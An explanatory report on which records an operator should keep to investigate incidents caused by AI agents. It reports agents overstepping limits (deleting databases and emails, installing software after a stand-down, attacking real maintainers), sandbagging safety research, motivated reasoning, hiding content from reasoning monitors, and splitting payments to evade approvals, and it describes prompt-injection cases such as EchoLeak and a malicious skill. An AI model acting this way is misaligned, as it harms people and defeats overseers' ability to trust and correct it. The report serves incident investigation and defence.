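# Audit records an operator needs after an AI agent causes an incident

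## What has to be established after an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. While a chatbot answers questions in text, an agent can also query a database, send an email or make a payment, then check the result and continue. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it in its own work and is responsible for what it does. When something goes wrong, the operator has to find out what happened, which depends on records that someone chose to keep beforehand.

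*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported cases. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the system. The agent OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. Another agent got a file path wrong in a delete command and erased a user's home directory. None of these three accounts mentions an attacker.

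All three are incidents under the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Deleting a customer database is an incident, but it would be a hazard if a permission check had stopped the delete command.

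### One run of an agent

Agents from different companies work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a repeating cycle, the agent loop, as the core of every agent. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes the steps in that cycle.

When a person gives an AI agent a task, the harness, which is the software around the model, combines the task with standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation. The model's context is everything it has to read at a given step. From this context, the model produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to a program or service. The harness, not the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output from the longer context. The cycle ends when an output contains no tool call. In most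 systems the harness also writes the transcript, which is the ordered record of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks a model to fix the failing tests in a program. The model issues a tool call to run the tests, and the result lists three failures. It then issues calls to read two files, make an edit, and run the tests again, and this time they pass. Finally, it sends the user a short message saying that the bug is fixed. Larger jobs can chain dozens of calls.

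Even this small job crosses several boundaries, which are points where information, authority or action passes between the agent and a person, system or company outside it. A person gives the agent the task. The agent reads file contents from a disk, though in another job it might read a web page or a stranger's email. It runs commands under credentials that somebody issued. Its edit takes effect in a destination system, here the file store, which may keep its own log. The agent then sends the person a closing message. This message is also model output, so it is good evidence of what the model wrote but weak evidence that the tests passed, and the test result is better evidence of that.

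Some features of the loop make later reconstruction harder. The context grows with every step, and when it nears its limit, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, so early instructions may drop out. The owner of the deleted emails blamed this kind of summarising for the loss of her instruction to wait. When an agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, only the sub-agent's final response enters the main agent's context, not the steps behind it. A refusal also does not necessarily end an attempt, because the model receives the rejection as a tool result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

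Suppose a company has an agent that reads supplier invoices and prepares payments, and the agent sends money to the wrong account. The payment system has an entry for a valid payment, but the operator can't tell from that entry whether the invoice was forged or the model misread a genuine one.

That entry is a record, a stored account of an event. How useful a set of records is depends on its coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant events that are recorded. If the agent made ten payments and the log contains nine, coverage is 90%. Fidelity is the share of the details needed to reconstruct each recorded event that are kept. A log that lists all ten payments but no receiving accounts has full coverage and poor fidelity. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log of database calls that omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor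 can count the calls but can't tell what any of them did.

### Why a server log is not enough

Organisations already keep logs of which account made each request to a mail server or database, when, and whether it succeeded. Investigators of an ordinary break-in can search these logs for irregularities, such as a run of failed logins. But an agent usually acts with valid credentials from its operator, so the entry for a mistaken payment looks just like the entry for a correct one. The log does not record why the agent made the request or what text prompted it.

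*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. Every action runs under a trusted identity, so the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company notices late. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The weakness does not depend on an attacker. SC Media, a security trade publication, observes that an agent can stay within normal system parameters while going beyond its task, and that standard alarms respond to volume, speed or known attack patterns.

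Running the agent again will not reliably show what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because model output is partly random and the context varies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during the run, so the original conditions may also be gone. The paper treats an agent incident as a trajectory through reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas a failure in an older AI system might come down to one input and one output. If that is right, someone has to record the trajectory as it happens.

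Server logs are still valuable because they are kept outside the agent and record what took effect, but they tend to lack a link to the other records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes such a link. Each tool call in the transcript has an identifier that also appears in the matching result and in separate log files. An investigator can use it to match the sources, and a call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering.

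### Audit records and monitoring

An audit record must allow someone who was not there to decide, perhaps months later, what happened and whether the rules allowed it. An operator may already collect data about its agents for other purposes. Performance monitoring, which engineers call observability, tracks speed, cost and error rates, and a sample is often enough for this. Live safety monitoring tries to catch dangerous actions in time to stop them. It may use a gateway, a component outside the agent that tool calls must pass through and that can block or hold a payment.

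Nian and colleagues argue that neither dashboards nor blocking can replace the audit record. A dashboard with every prompt and tool name can still lack approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against alteration. Blocking reduces harm, but the actions that get through still need to be recorded. In their example, an agent queries customer records and tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the query and the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the first email passed the check or the agent rewrote a blocked one to get round the rule. The blocked attempt may be the most informative entry, given how models tend to respond to refusals. The same system can serve both functions, since a gateway that checks each call is also well placed to record the call, the decision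 and the outcome.

### The questions an investigation must answer

Nian and colleagues identify five questions that a defensible verdict has to answer: what happened, in what circumstances, whether it broke a rule, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs in detail an incident at a university lab that illustrates how much work it takes to answer each one.

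The lab ran six agents. Its principal investigator had decided not to install a software tool, and an oversight agent had told the primary agent, which acknowledged the decision. Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion, and the primary agent argued for it. The investigator replied "continué", which they habitually used as filler to mean "keep talking", but the agent took it as approval and began installing the tool.

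The system's logs record that over the next twelve minutes the agent installed 107 unauthorised components, overwrote the registry of its own skills, installed a package for the whole machine, and tried an administrator command that the system refused. The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide package about 18 hours later but missed the 107 component directories and the corrupted registry, which a forensic review found days after the event. An investigation has to establish what the agent's commands changed as well as which commands it ran, and a plausible early account may leave out most of the changes.

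The forwarded thread, the one ambiguous word, and the earlier decision against installing are all in the messages. From the list of commands alone, an investigator would see none of these circumstances, only a series of installations by an account with permission to make them.

It is not straightforward to determine whether the agent broke a rule, because the lab had no policy on installing software and the agent's guidelines conflicted. The agent was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to try to work things out before asking. The clearest rule was the stand-down message. Nian and colleagues allow for three verdicts: complied, violated, or undecidable from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, an operator cannot tell from a log without approvals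 whether a payment had the approval it needed. The proof covers only rules that a machine can check, so a person has to interpret whether "continué" amounted to permission.

To assign responsibility, an operator needs to know the delegation chain, which runs from the person who gave the task, through each agent, to the credential used for the action. In the lab, the agent issued the commands, the investigator gave the ambiguous reply, and whoever configured the system had allowed unrestricted shell access without checks on what the agent ran. Records can establish those facts, but deciding how to divide the blame takes further judgement. In a bigger organisation, even the facts may be missing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* notes that when agents operate through shared service accounts or borrowed user tokens, it becomes hard to tell which agent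 acted, let alone for whom.

The operator also has to establish whether the evidence can be trusted. Cuadros and Maiga built their timeline on interaction logs, shell history, messages between agents, configuration files and the forensic review. They also questioned the agent afterwards but gave its answers less weight, as self-report, which seems right. The agent attributed its error to misreading "continue". That may well be correct, but the explanation is another model output, produced after the fact. The other four answers depend on whether the evidence can be trusted, because a record that looks complete is of little use if somebody could have changed it unnoticed. Auditors have graded measures to address this risk.

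Whether an answer is sufficient also depends on its purpose, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider the purpose of incident reporting still undefined. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the exact model version and settings, while a court may care more about proof that the evidence is authentic. An operator that prepares for only one of these purposes may lack the records needed for the other.

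### Finding the cause

Even a complete account of what the agent did doesn't explain why it did it. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for investigating the causes. It draws on the "human factors" methods of aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, and it links each kind of cause to the information that could confirm it or rule it out.

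System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one job to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to one job, such as an unclear task, a tool with more access than it needs, or a web page with false or malicious content. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent responds to these factors. It may overlook or misunderstand an input, choose badly among options, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. The term describes observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

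| Kind of cause | Example | Information that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The harness fails to filter hidden instructions | Standing instructions, harness logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factor | An email in the inbox contains malicious text | User prompts, outside content the model read, tool versions, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive error | The model treats that text as a request from its user | Reasoning traces, model responses and actions |

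The examples in this section are based on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ezell and colleagues use as their case study. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that the harness did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output, but it doesn't establish whether the model failed to tell the hidden command from a user's request or recognised the difference and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs. To find out which one occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and the model's reasoning trace. Judging whether the fix was adequate would also require documentation of Copilot's defences before and after it.

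Reasoning traces are an important part of that list, but they are also its least reliable item. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions. SC Media says that most production systems do not expose internal reasoning at all, so their operators cannot collect it as evidence. It recommends a decision trace instead, which records what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. Pustozerova and colleagues, however, want all reasoning output saved. An operator can follow both recommendations by keeping the reasoning text where the platform supplies it and making sure that no essential finding depends on it.

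Pustozerova and colleagues also regard the framework as meant for incidents without an attacker. For security incidents, they would add records of reads and writes to the agent's memory, to detect tampering; delegation and trust boundaries, to locate the origin of a breach; and communication among agents. An operator often will not know at first whether there was an attacker, so leaving out these additional records would be unwise.

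How far an investigator can test any of these causes depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the same incident supports different conclusions at different levels of access. An operator that rents its model from a developer may be able to examine the context and the tool calls, but it will rarely see the training data or know what changed between two versions of the model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs and hand them to investigators on request. Until a developer does so, many of the system factors in the operator's account will remain hypotheses.

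## What should be recorded of what the agent was told and what it read?

Even an operator that rents its model can record nearly everything that goes into the model while the agent works, and many investigations depend on those inputs. In the invoice example, a copy of the invoice as the model received it would usually show whether a criminal forged it or the model misread it.

In a September 2026 paper, Pustozerova and colleagues list what a report on a security incident should contain. The paper also compares agents with older AI systems, using OECD and EU definitions. The 23 experts who wrote it, from universities and industry, each contributed within their own field and do not necessarily agree with every part. The list is informed opinion, and the paper calls it preliminary and does not test it on past incidents.

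The resulting table has 17 elements. Six describe the agent and what led to the incident: messages exchanged with the user, reasoning output, the origin of external data, everything the agent read and wrote, and its autonomy, both as designed and as exercised. Seven cover capabilities, such as the tools available, the tools used and the identity behind each action. Four cover how several agents worked together. Many elements come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened, because an agent chooses which tools to use and which sub-agents to call only at run time. The table has no rows for the model's version, its settings or its standing instructions, so an operator has to add them.

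A minimum set for the incoming side looks like this:

| Record | Minimum fields | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Who or what started it, when, through which channel; the exact words and attachments; later corrections | Did the agent exceed its instructions or follow them? |
| Context | The full input to each model call, in order, with the origin of each part | What was in front of the model when it produced this action? |
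| Retrieved material | Source, time, version or full copy, which agent read it | Was the source wrong, or did the model misread it? |
| Memory | Every read and write, with time, writer, and the value before and after | When did a false entry get in, and which tasks relied on it? |
| Model call | Exact model version, settings, request identifier, complete output | Which model produced the output, and did the harness carry it out correctly? |
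| Configuration | Standing instructions, tool list, permissions, harness version, dates of changes | Had somebody changed the agent before it failed? |

### The task

A task can start with a person's message, a timer, an incoming email or a request from another agent. The record must identify that source and include its exact words. A ticket title is not enough, because small differences in wording can change what an agent does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, planting malicious code in software other people use. When the researchers added that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially. A ticket titled "security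 exercise" would not show which version of the task the agent received.

The wording of an instruction also determines whether an investigator can judge if the agent followed it. An investigator can check whether an agent obeyed a request for a three-sentence summary, but a request for a "concise" one is open to interpretation, as Ezell and colleagues point out. If the instruction was vague, the investigator may have to conclude that the agent chose one of several reasonable readings.

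Corrections, approvals and orders to stop belong in the same record as the original task, as the ambiguous "continué" in the university lab illustrates.

### The context at each model call

Suppose a manager sends "stop" at 10:02 and the agent pays an invoice at 10:03. The message log shows the order of events, but not whether the harness had passed the message to the model by then. To find out, the operator needs a record of the exact context the harness sent in each model call.

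A chat history is a poor substitute for a saved copy of the model's context, because the harness selects, trims and rearranges material before the model reads it. Ezell and colleagues describe a software agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. The terminal's log would contain every message. An investigator could compare that log with the saved context and trace the failure to the harness. With only the log, the investigator might conclude that the model had ignored the errors.

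The record also needs to label where each part of the context came from. Developers want models to prioritize the operator's standing instructions over a user's request, and both over text that a tool returns. If the record doesn't separate the three, nobody can tell whether the model followed the operator's instructions or a sentence in a stranger's email.

When a harness replaces old messages with a summary written by a model, the agent bases its later work on that summary, including any mistakes in it. An operator should keep both the summary and the messages it replaced.

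A complete transcript lets investigators replay an incident with different information, as an investigation at AISI did. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious code change to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They condensed the transcript up to just before the attack into the kind of summary the harness makes, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue from there with simulated tools.

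Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. These results count against the most charitable explanation, that the model lacked the facts. Without the original transcript, the team would have had no realistic starting point for the test.

### Retrieved documents and web pages

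For material the agent fetched, Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording its source, when it was retrieved, which agent consumed it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered memory. Software can log most of this as it happens. The investigator must judge whether a document influenced a decision, because a harness can at best estimate that.

Pustozerova and colleagues accept a version number for external data when a reliable one exists, and otherwise want the data itself. For a contract in a document system that numbers its versions, the version number may be enough. A web page needs a full copy because its owner can change it at any time. The copy should preserve the raw text, since a screenshot can miss instructions that the model can read but a person cannot see. Hidden text of this kind made EchoLeak possible. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can later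 confirm that a copy is genuine, but the operator still needs to save the copy.

In the invoice case, the operator needs copies of both the original file and the converted text. Many systems convert a PDF to plain text before the model reads it, and the conversion can garble an account number. If the original file has the wrong number, the invoice was false. If the file is right and the converted text is wrong, the conversion failed. If both are right, the model probably made the error.

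The record should also include failed reads. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when the order system limits its requests. A log of only successful retrievals would omit the failed lookup, and the advice would look like poor judgement by the model. The record should also cover messages from other agents, since an error in one agent's output can pass to another agent that takes it as input.

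### Memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks, which engineers call memory, so something an agent reads in one task can cause harm in a later one. For example, in March the invoice agent might read an email falsely claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and save the new account number to memory. In June it might then pay a genuine invoice from that supplier into the false account. Everything the agent read from outside in June would be authentic, so an investigator who examined only that task could not trace where the wrong number came from.

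A record of the March write would let the operator trace the false entry back to the email. With the values from before and after the write, the operator can restore the correct number and see what the agent stored. Records of reads are just as important, because they identify every other payment that relied on the false entry. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that a version number is enough for memory the agent cannot change, but they want the full content recorded for any memory it can write to. They also want the record of changes to resist tampering, because an attacker who can plant a false entry has good reason to remove the trace.

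### The model call

A model's name does not always identify which version ran. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version became excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several changes had combined badly, though each seemed beneficial. An operator who had recorded only the name "GPT-4o" would have had to infer the version from the date. If a provider offers dated or numbered versions, the operator should request a specific one and record it with every call.

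Settings such as the degree of randomness, the maximum length and, in recent models, the reasoning effort can also alter the output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI vendors document, describes an Anthropic feature that lets the model determine for each request whether to reason and how much. An investigator who finds no reasoning text therefore needs the settings to tell whether the model skipped reasoning or its text is missing from the record.

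The request identifier is a code for a single call that lets an operator match its own entry with the provider's. The recorded output should be the complete response as it arrived, before the harness extracted a tool call from it. The operator can then compare the response with the action taken and see, for example, whether the harness deleted a different folder from the one named in the response.

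### The configuration in force

An agent's behaviour can change overnight when someone edits the text or software around the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. As Ezell and colleagues recount, xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every use. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator could not have identified this cause from the conversations alone.

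An operator can save the whole configuration, including permissions, at the start of each run and log any change during it. The tool list should include each tool's version and the description that the model reads, because attackers can hide instructions in a description. The record must also show the permissions in force when the incident occurred, because, as Infosecurity Magazine observes, a policy of minimal access does not prove that the agent had minimal access at that moment. The record of the agent's actions should cover which identity it used and who had delegated the work to it.

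Configuration also affected how much freedom the agent had. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish theoretical autonomy, the freedom the design allows, from effective autonomy, the freedom the agent exercised leading up to the incident. In one of their examples, an agent writes code that exposes private data, but a person presses "approve" before it goes live. In another, a user has authorised the agent to act continuously, and it runs insecure code that nobody has looked at. The permitted level of autonomy can vary by tool, by type of action and by point in the run, so an investigator can learn little about a particular action from a label such as "human in the loop".

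The two kinds of autonomy can differ even when the approval system has no fault. Suppose a person must approve the first payment to any new supplier. If the agent changes an existing supplier's account number, the next payment goes through without approval. Someone checking the configuration would see a working safeguard, and would need the events of the run to find out that the agent had acted alone. The paper leaves open how best to document autonomy. For now, an operator has to store both the approval rules and the actual approvals, then compare them for each incident.

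### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts, though some providers return only a summary of it. This text can reveal things that the model's actions do not. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. In one of AISI's transcripts, Mythos 5's reasoning described a public discussion as "presumably staged" but noted that another user in it was real. An investigator who had only the tool calls would not know that this warning sign had appeared in the model's output before it acted.

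*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that monitoring a model's reasoning was more effective than monitoring its actions alone in practical settings, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

Even so, the text is not a reliable account of the cause, because it can omit what changed the outcome. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often gave false justifications and didn't mention the hint.

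Those models are old, and the test is open to a reasonable objection. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the original test passed other tests of faithfulness. Even so, an invoice agent's reasoning might cite the purchase order when the account number came from a stranger's email, and an investigator could not rule that out from the reasoning alone.

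The AISI investigation found a similar problem in a much newer model. The software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found them more often in Mythos 5's responses than in those of any other model they tested. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The team considers this evidence of motivated reasoning. An investigator who took the justifications at face value would report that the model had made an honest mistake about whether the maintainer was real.

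Questioning the model afterwards does not solve the problem. With about four additions to the summary, most of Mythos 5's answers to direct questions described the attack as harmful and out of scope, yet it continued to attack when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared showed this kind of gap between answers and actions, though for some it depended on how the team phrased the question.

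Reasoning that doesn't mention harm or intent is also hard to interpret. Across the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report which found that Astra completed about 10% of hidden checklist items when researchers framed a coding task as safety research, against about 16% when they framed a matching task as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, an operator searching the reasoning would have found no obvious decision to do worse. The cause is still uncertain, but one OpenAI researcher suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspect without openly refusing them.

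Evidence from late 2026 suggests that written reasoning will become less useful to investigators. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could, without writing out any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without written steps can also reach a decision that leaves no trace in the record.

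Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. Financial Express reports that when the reasoning was roughly a thousand tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter it only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time, and Astra 60.9%. AISI found that models still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and it has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use without being told to.

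In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write. Better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. If so, an operator cannot assume that reasoning text will remain as informative after an upgrade.

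Reasoning can mislead the person or model that reviews it. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of them when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the decline, and the result conflicts with the general finding of *Monitoring Monitorability*, so it may be specific to those two related models. It is still a good reason to establish the facts from inputs and tool calls before reading the reasoning.

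At that point the reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. If it mentions an email announcing new bank details, the investigator can look for that email in the saved context. If the email is there, it is a likely source for the wrong number. If it is not, either the model invented it or the context record is incomplete, and both possibilities need checking.

### Why a rerun cannot replace the record

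An operator that plans to investigate incidents by rerunning the agent still needs most of the same records for the rerun to be useful. AISI's team needed the original transcript to recreate the situation. It also had to simulate the tools, partly because real ones could have repeated the harm, and the simulator based its replies on the transcript. An operator that had not saved the tool results would have to invent them, and the model would then be responding to a different situation.

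Models may also behave differently when they detect a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the reconstruction because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in these reruns, and they suspect this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility of a test. An operator that reran its own agent and saw it behave well could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

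Even a realistic rerun can only show how often a behavior occurs. The 3 attacks in 25 runs indicate how readily Mythos 5 would ignore an explicit prohibition, which helps in judging whether a fix is adequate, but they can't show what a particular agent read and did on a particular day.

Replaying a stored record is different because the model does not act again. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI later ran the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An operator can test a new safeguard in the same way if it kept the record of the original run.

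## What should be recorded of what the agent did, and on whose authority?

An operator may learn from the saved inputs that the wrong account number came from a stranger's email. It still has to establish what the agent did with that number, whether any money moved, and who had authorised the payment. Four components can record this, and each captures something the others miss: the harness that issues the tool call, the gateway that allows or blocks it, the destination system that carries it out, and the operating system and network underneath.

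### The tool call

The action a model proposes can differ from the action that runs, and both can differ from the effect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for an agent log, therefore has separate fields for the proposed tool and arguments, the exact command sent, and the observable outcome. A harness may fill in a default currency or expand a shortened file path before it sends a call, and a log of proposals alone would not show the change. The design also records whether the action ran in a development, test or production environment, which matters because a delete command that is routine in a test database can cause an incident in production.

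For a payment, the full arguments are the supplier, the receiving account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number. The entry also needs the result or error, and the times of the call. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, documentation for an agent that handles faults in cloud systems, describes a log with one event when a tool call starts and another when it ends. Both events carry the same call identifier, but only the end event holds the result. An investigator who finds a start event without an end event has to check the destination system, because the action may or may not have taken effect. A harness that logs a call only when it completes would leave no record of that call.

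The entry should include the tool's version as well as its name, because an update can change what the tool does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that a tool's code can drift from its published description, so that the audit trail misrepresents what happened. For example, a tool called "check_invoice" might, after an update, also mark the invoice as approved.

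Some designs protect confidential data by storing fingerprints instead of content. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample entry for a file read that records the output only as a fingerprint and a size. A fingerprint can only confirm that a saved copy matches the original, so the operator needs account numbers and amounts recorded in full.

### The gateway's decision

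A gateway entry should record which rule applied, the rule's version, the decision (allow, block or hold for a person to review) and the reason. The version matters because rules change. If the limit for unapproved payments was €10,000 on Monday and €1,000 on Friday, an investigator can't judge a Wednesday payment without knowing which limit the gateway was using.

Docker (2026), which sells a product of this kind, argues that a log collector can reconstruct allowed actions but that only the enforcement point can detect blocked and held ones. This is somewhat overstated, since a harness normally returns a refusal to the model and may keep it in the transcript, although the transcript is less likely to contain the rule and its version. Docker's records leave out parameter values, so an operator could tell from them that a policy had stopped a call but would need the harness's entry to find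 the amount or the recipient.

Surapani and colleagues give an example that shows why blocked calls should be recorded in as much detail as successful ones. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation asks for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes a call to the personnel system and then an email to that address, and the enforcement point blocks both. A log of completed actions would contain only a harmless calendar read. The operator can tell from the two blocked calls that somebody planted instructions in a calendar and that the model acted on them. Under the OECD's definition this is a hazard rather than an incident, and the next agent to read the invitation may have weaker controls.

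A blocked call can also change how an investigator judges a later one. Suppose a gateway holds any payment above €1,000 for approval, and a person refuses a payment of €4,800. The agent then sends five payments of €960. Each complies with the rule, so the investigator needs the record of the refused request to recognise that the agent split the payment to get past the limit.

Retries after a technical failure need the same treatment. If the payment system takes too long to reply, the harness may repeat a call that had already gone through and pay the supplier twice. If the record of each retry includes an attempt number and a link to the earlier attempt, an investigator can distinguish this from a case where the model itself issued the payment twice.

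Nian and colleagues point out that missing entries are ambiguous. If a log contains no approval, either none was given or nobody recorded it. They suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, and they regard the measurement problem as open. An operator can reduce the ambiguity by having the gateway write "no approval required" where that is the case.

What the gateway can record also depends on its position. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the mail service is harder to avoid, but it may have only a valid credential and a recipient to evaluate. In the calendar example, the mail service could log "external recipient" as its reason for blocking the email, but it could not connect the email with the invitation unless another component passed that information along.

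### What changed in the destination system

A successful tool call shows that the destination system accepted a request, but not that the data changed as intended. A payment system may accept and queue a payment that the bank rejects hours later. A database update with a mistyped supplier number can match no entries and still finish without an error. A single deletion can also remove linked records not named in the call.

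The destination system's log should therefore record the item that changed, its old and new values, the time, the account that made the change, and the tool call's identifier. As with memory, the operator needs the old value to undo a change, but a tool call that updates a supplier's bank details usually contains only the new account number. Many systems keep old values only if somebody switched on change history before the incident.

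Reading data changes nothing, but for a suspected leak the operator needs to know which files or customer records the system returned. Even that record may not show whether the data leaked. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes how the monitoring company Datadog monitors its own agents. One of its alerts links a suspicious prompt to sensitive tool output in the same session. The alert gives responders a possible leak to investigate, but to prove that data left the company they need another event, such as a response that exposed the data or a network request that sent it to an unauthorised address.

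### The operating system and the network

A coding agent's tool log may have only one entry for running a script that starts other programs, deletes files and contacts outside servers. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that scripts written during a run, direct calls to the operating system and background processes can all cause activity that is missing from the application's own trace. At the operating-system level, the operator should record which process started which, under what account and with what command. The operator should also record the files each process created, changed, renamed or deleted, and the address, time and size of every outbound connection.

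These records can show that an attack succeeded when the transcript suggests it failed. Datadog's researchers found a malicious skill (an add-on package of instructions) for the coding agent Claude Code and reproduced its effect in a controlled test. Commands in the skill ran while the software was still preparing the text for the model, and sent a login token to a destination the attacker controlled. The model then read the skill and refused to run it. An investigator with only the model's inputs and outputs would see the refusal and might conclude that the defence had worked, but a process log and a connection log would show the theft.

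Traffic can also bypass the gateway when no attacker is involved. Levine and colleagues report that Datadog found applications in its own environment that contacted model providers directly, and that an inventory based on gateway traffic would have missed them. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues tested four popular agents similar to OpenClaw in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). All four enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may also get past the rules. This is a good reason to collect file records from a layer below the agent.

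Operating-system records don't show the purpose of an agent's actions. *AgentSight* (2025) describes operating-system tools that observe every action but can't distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. An investigator might see that process 4121 opened a connection at 10:04 but find nothing that links the connection to a task such as processing an invoice.

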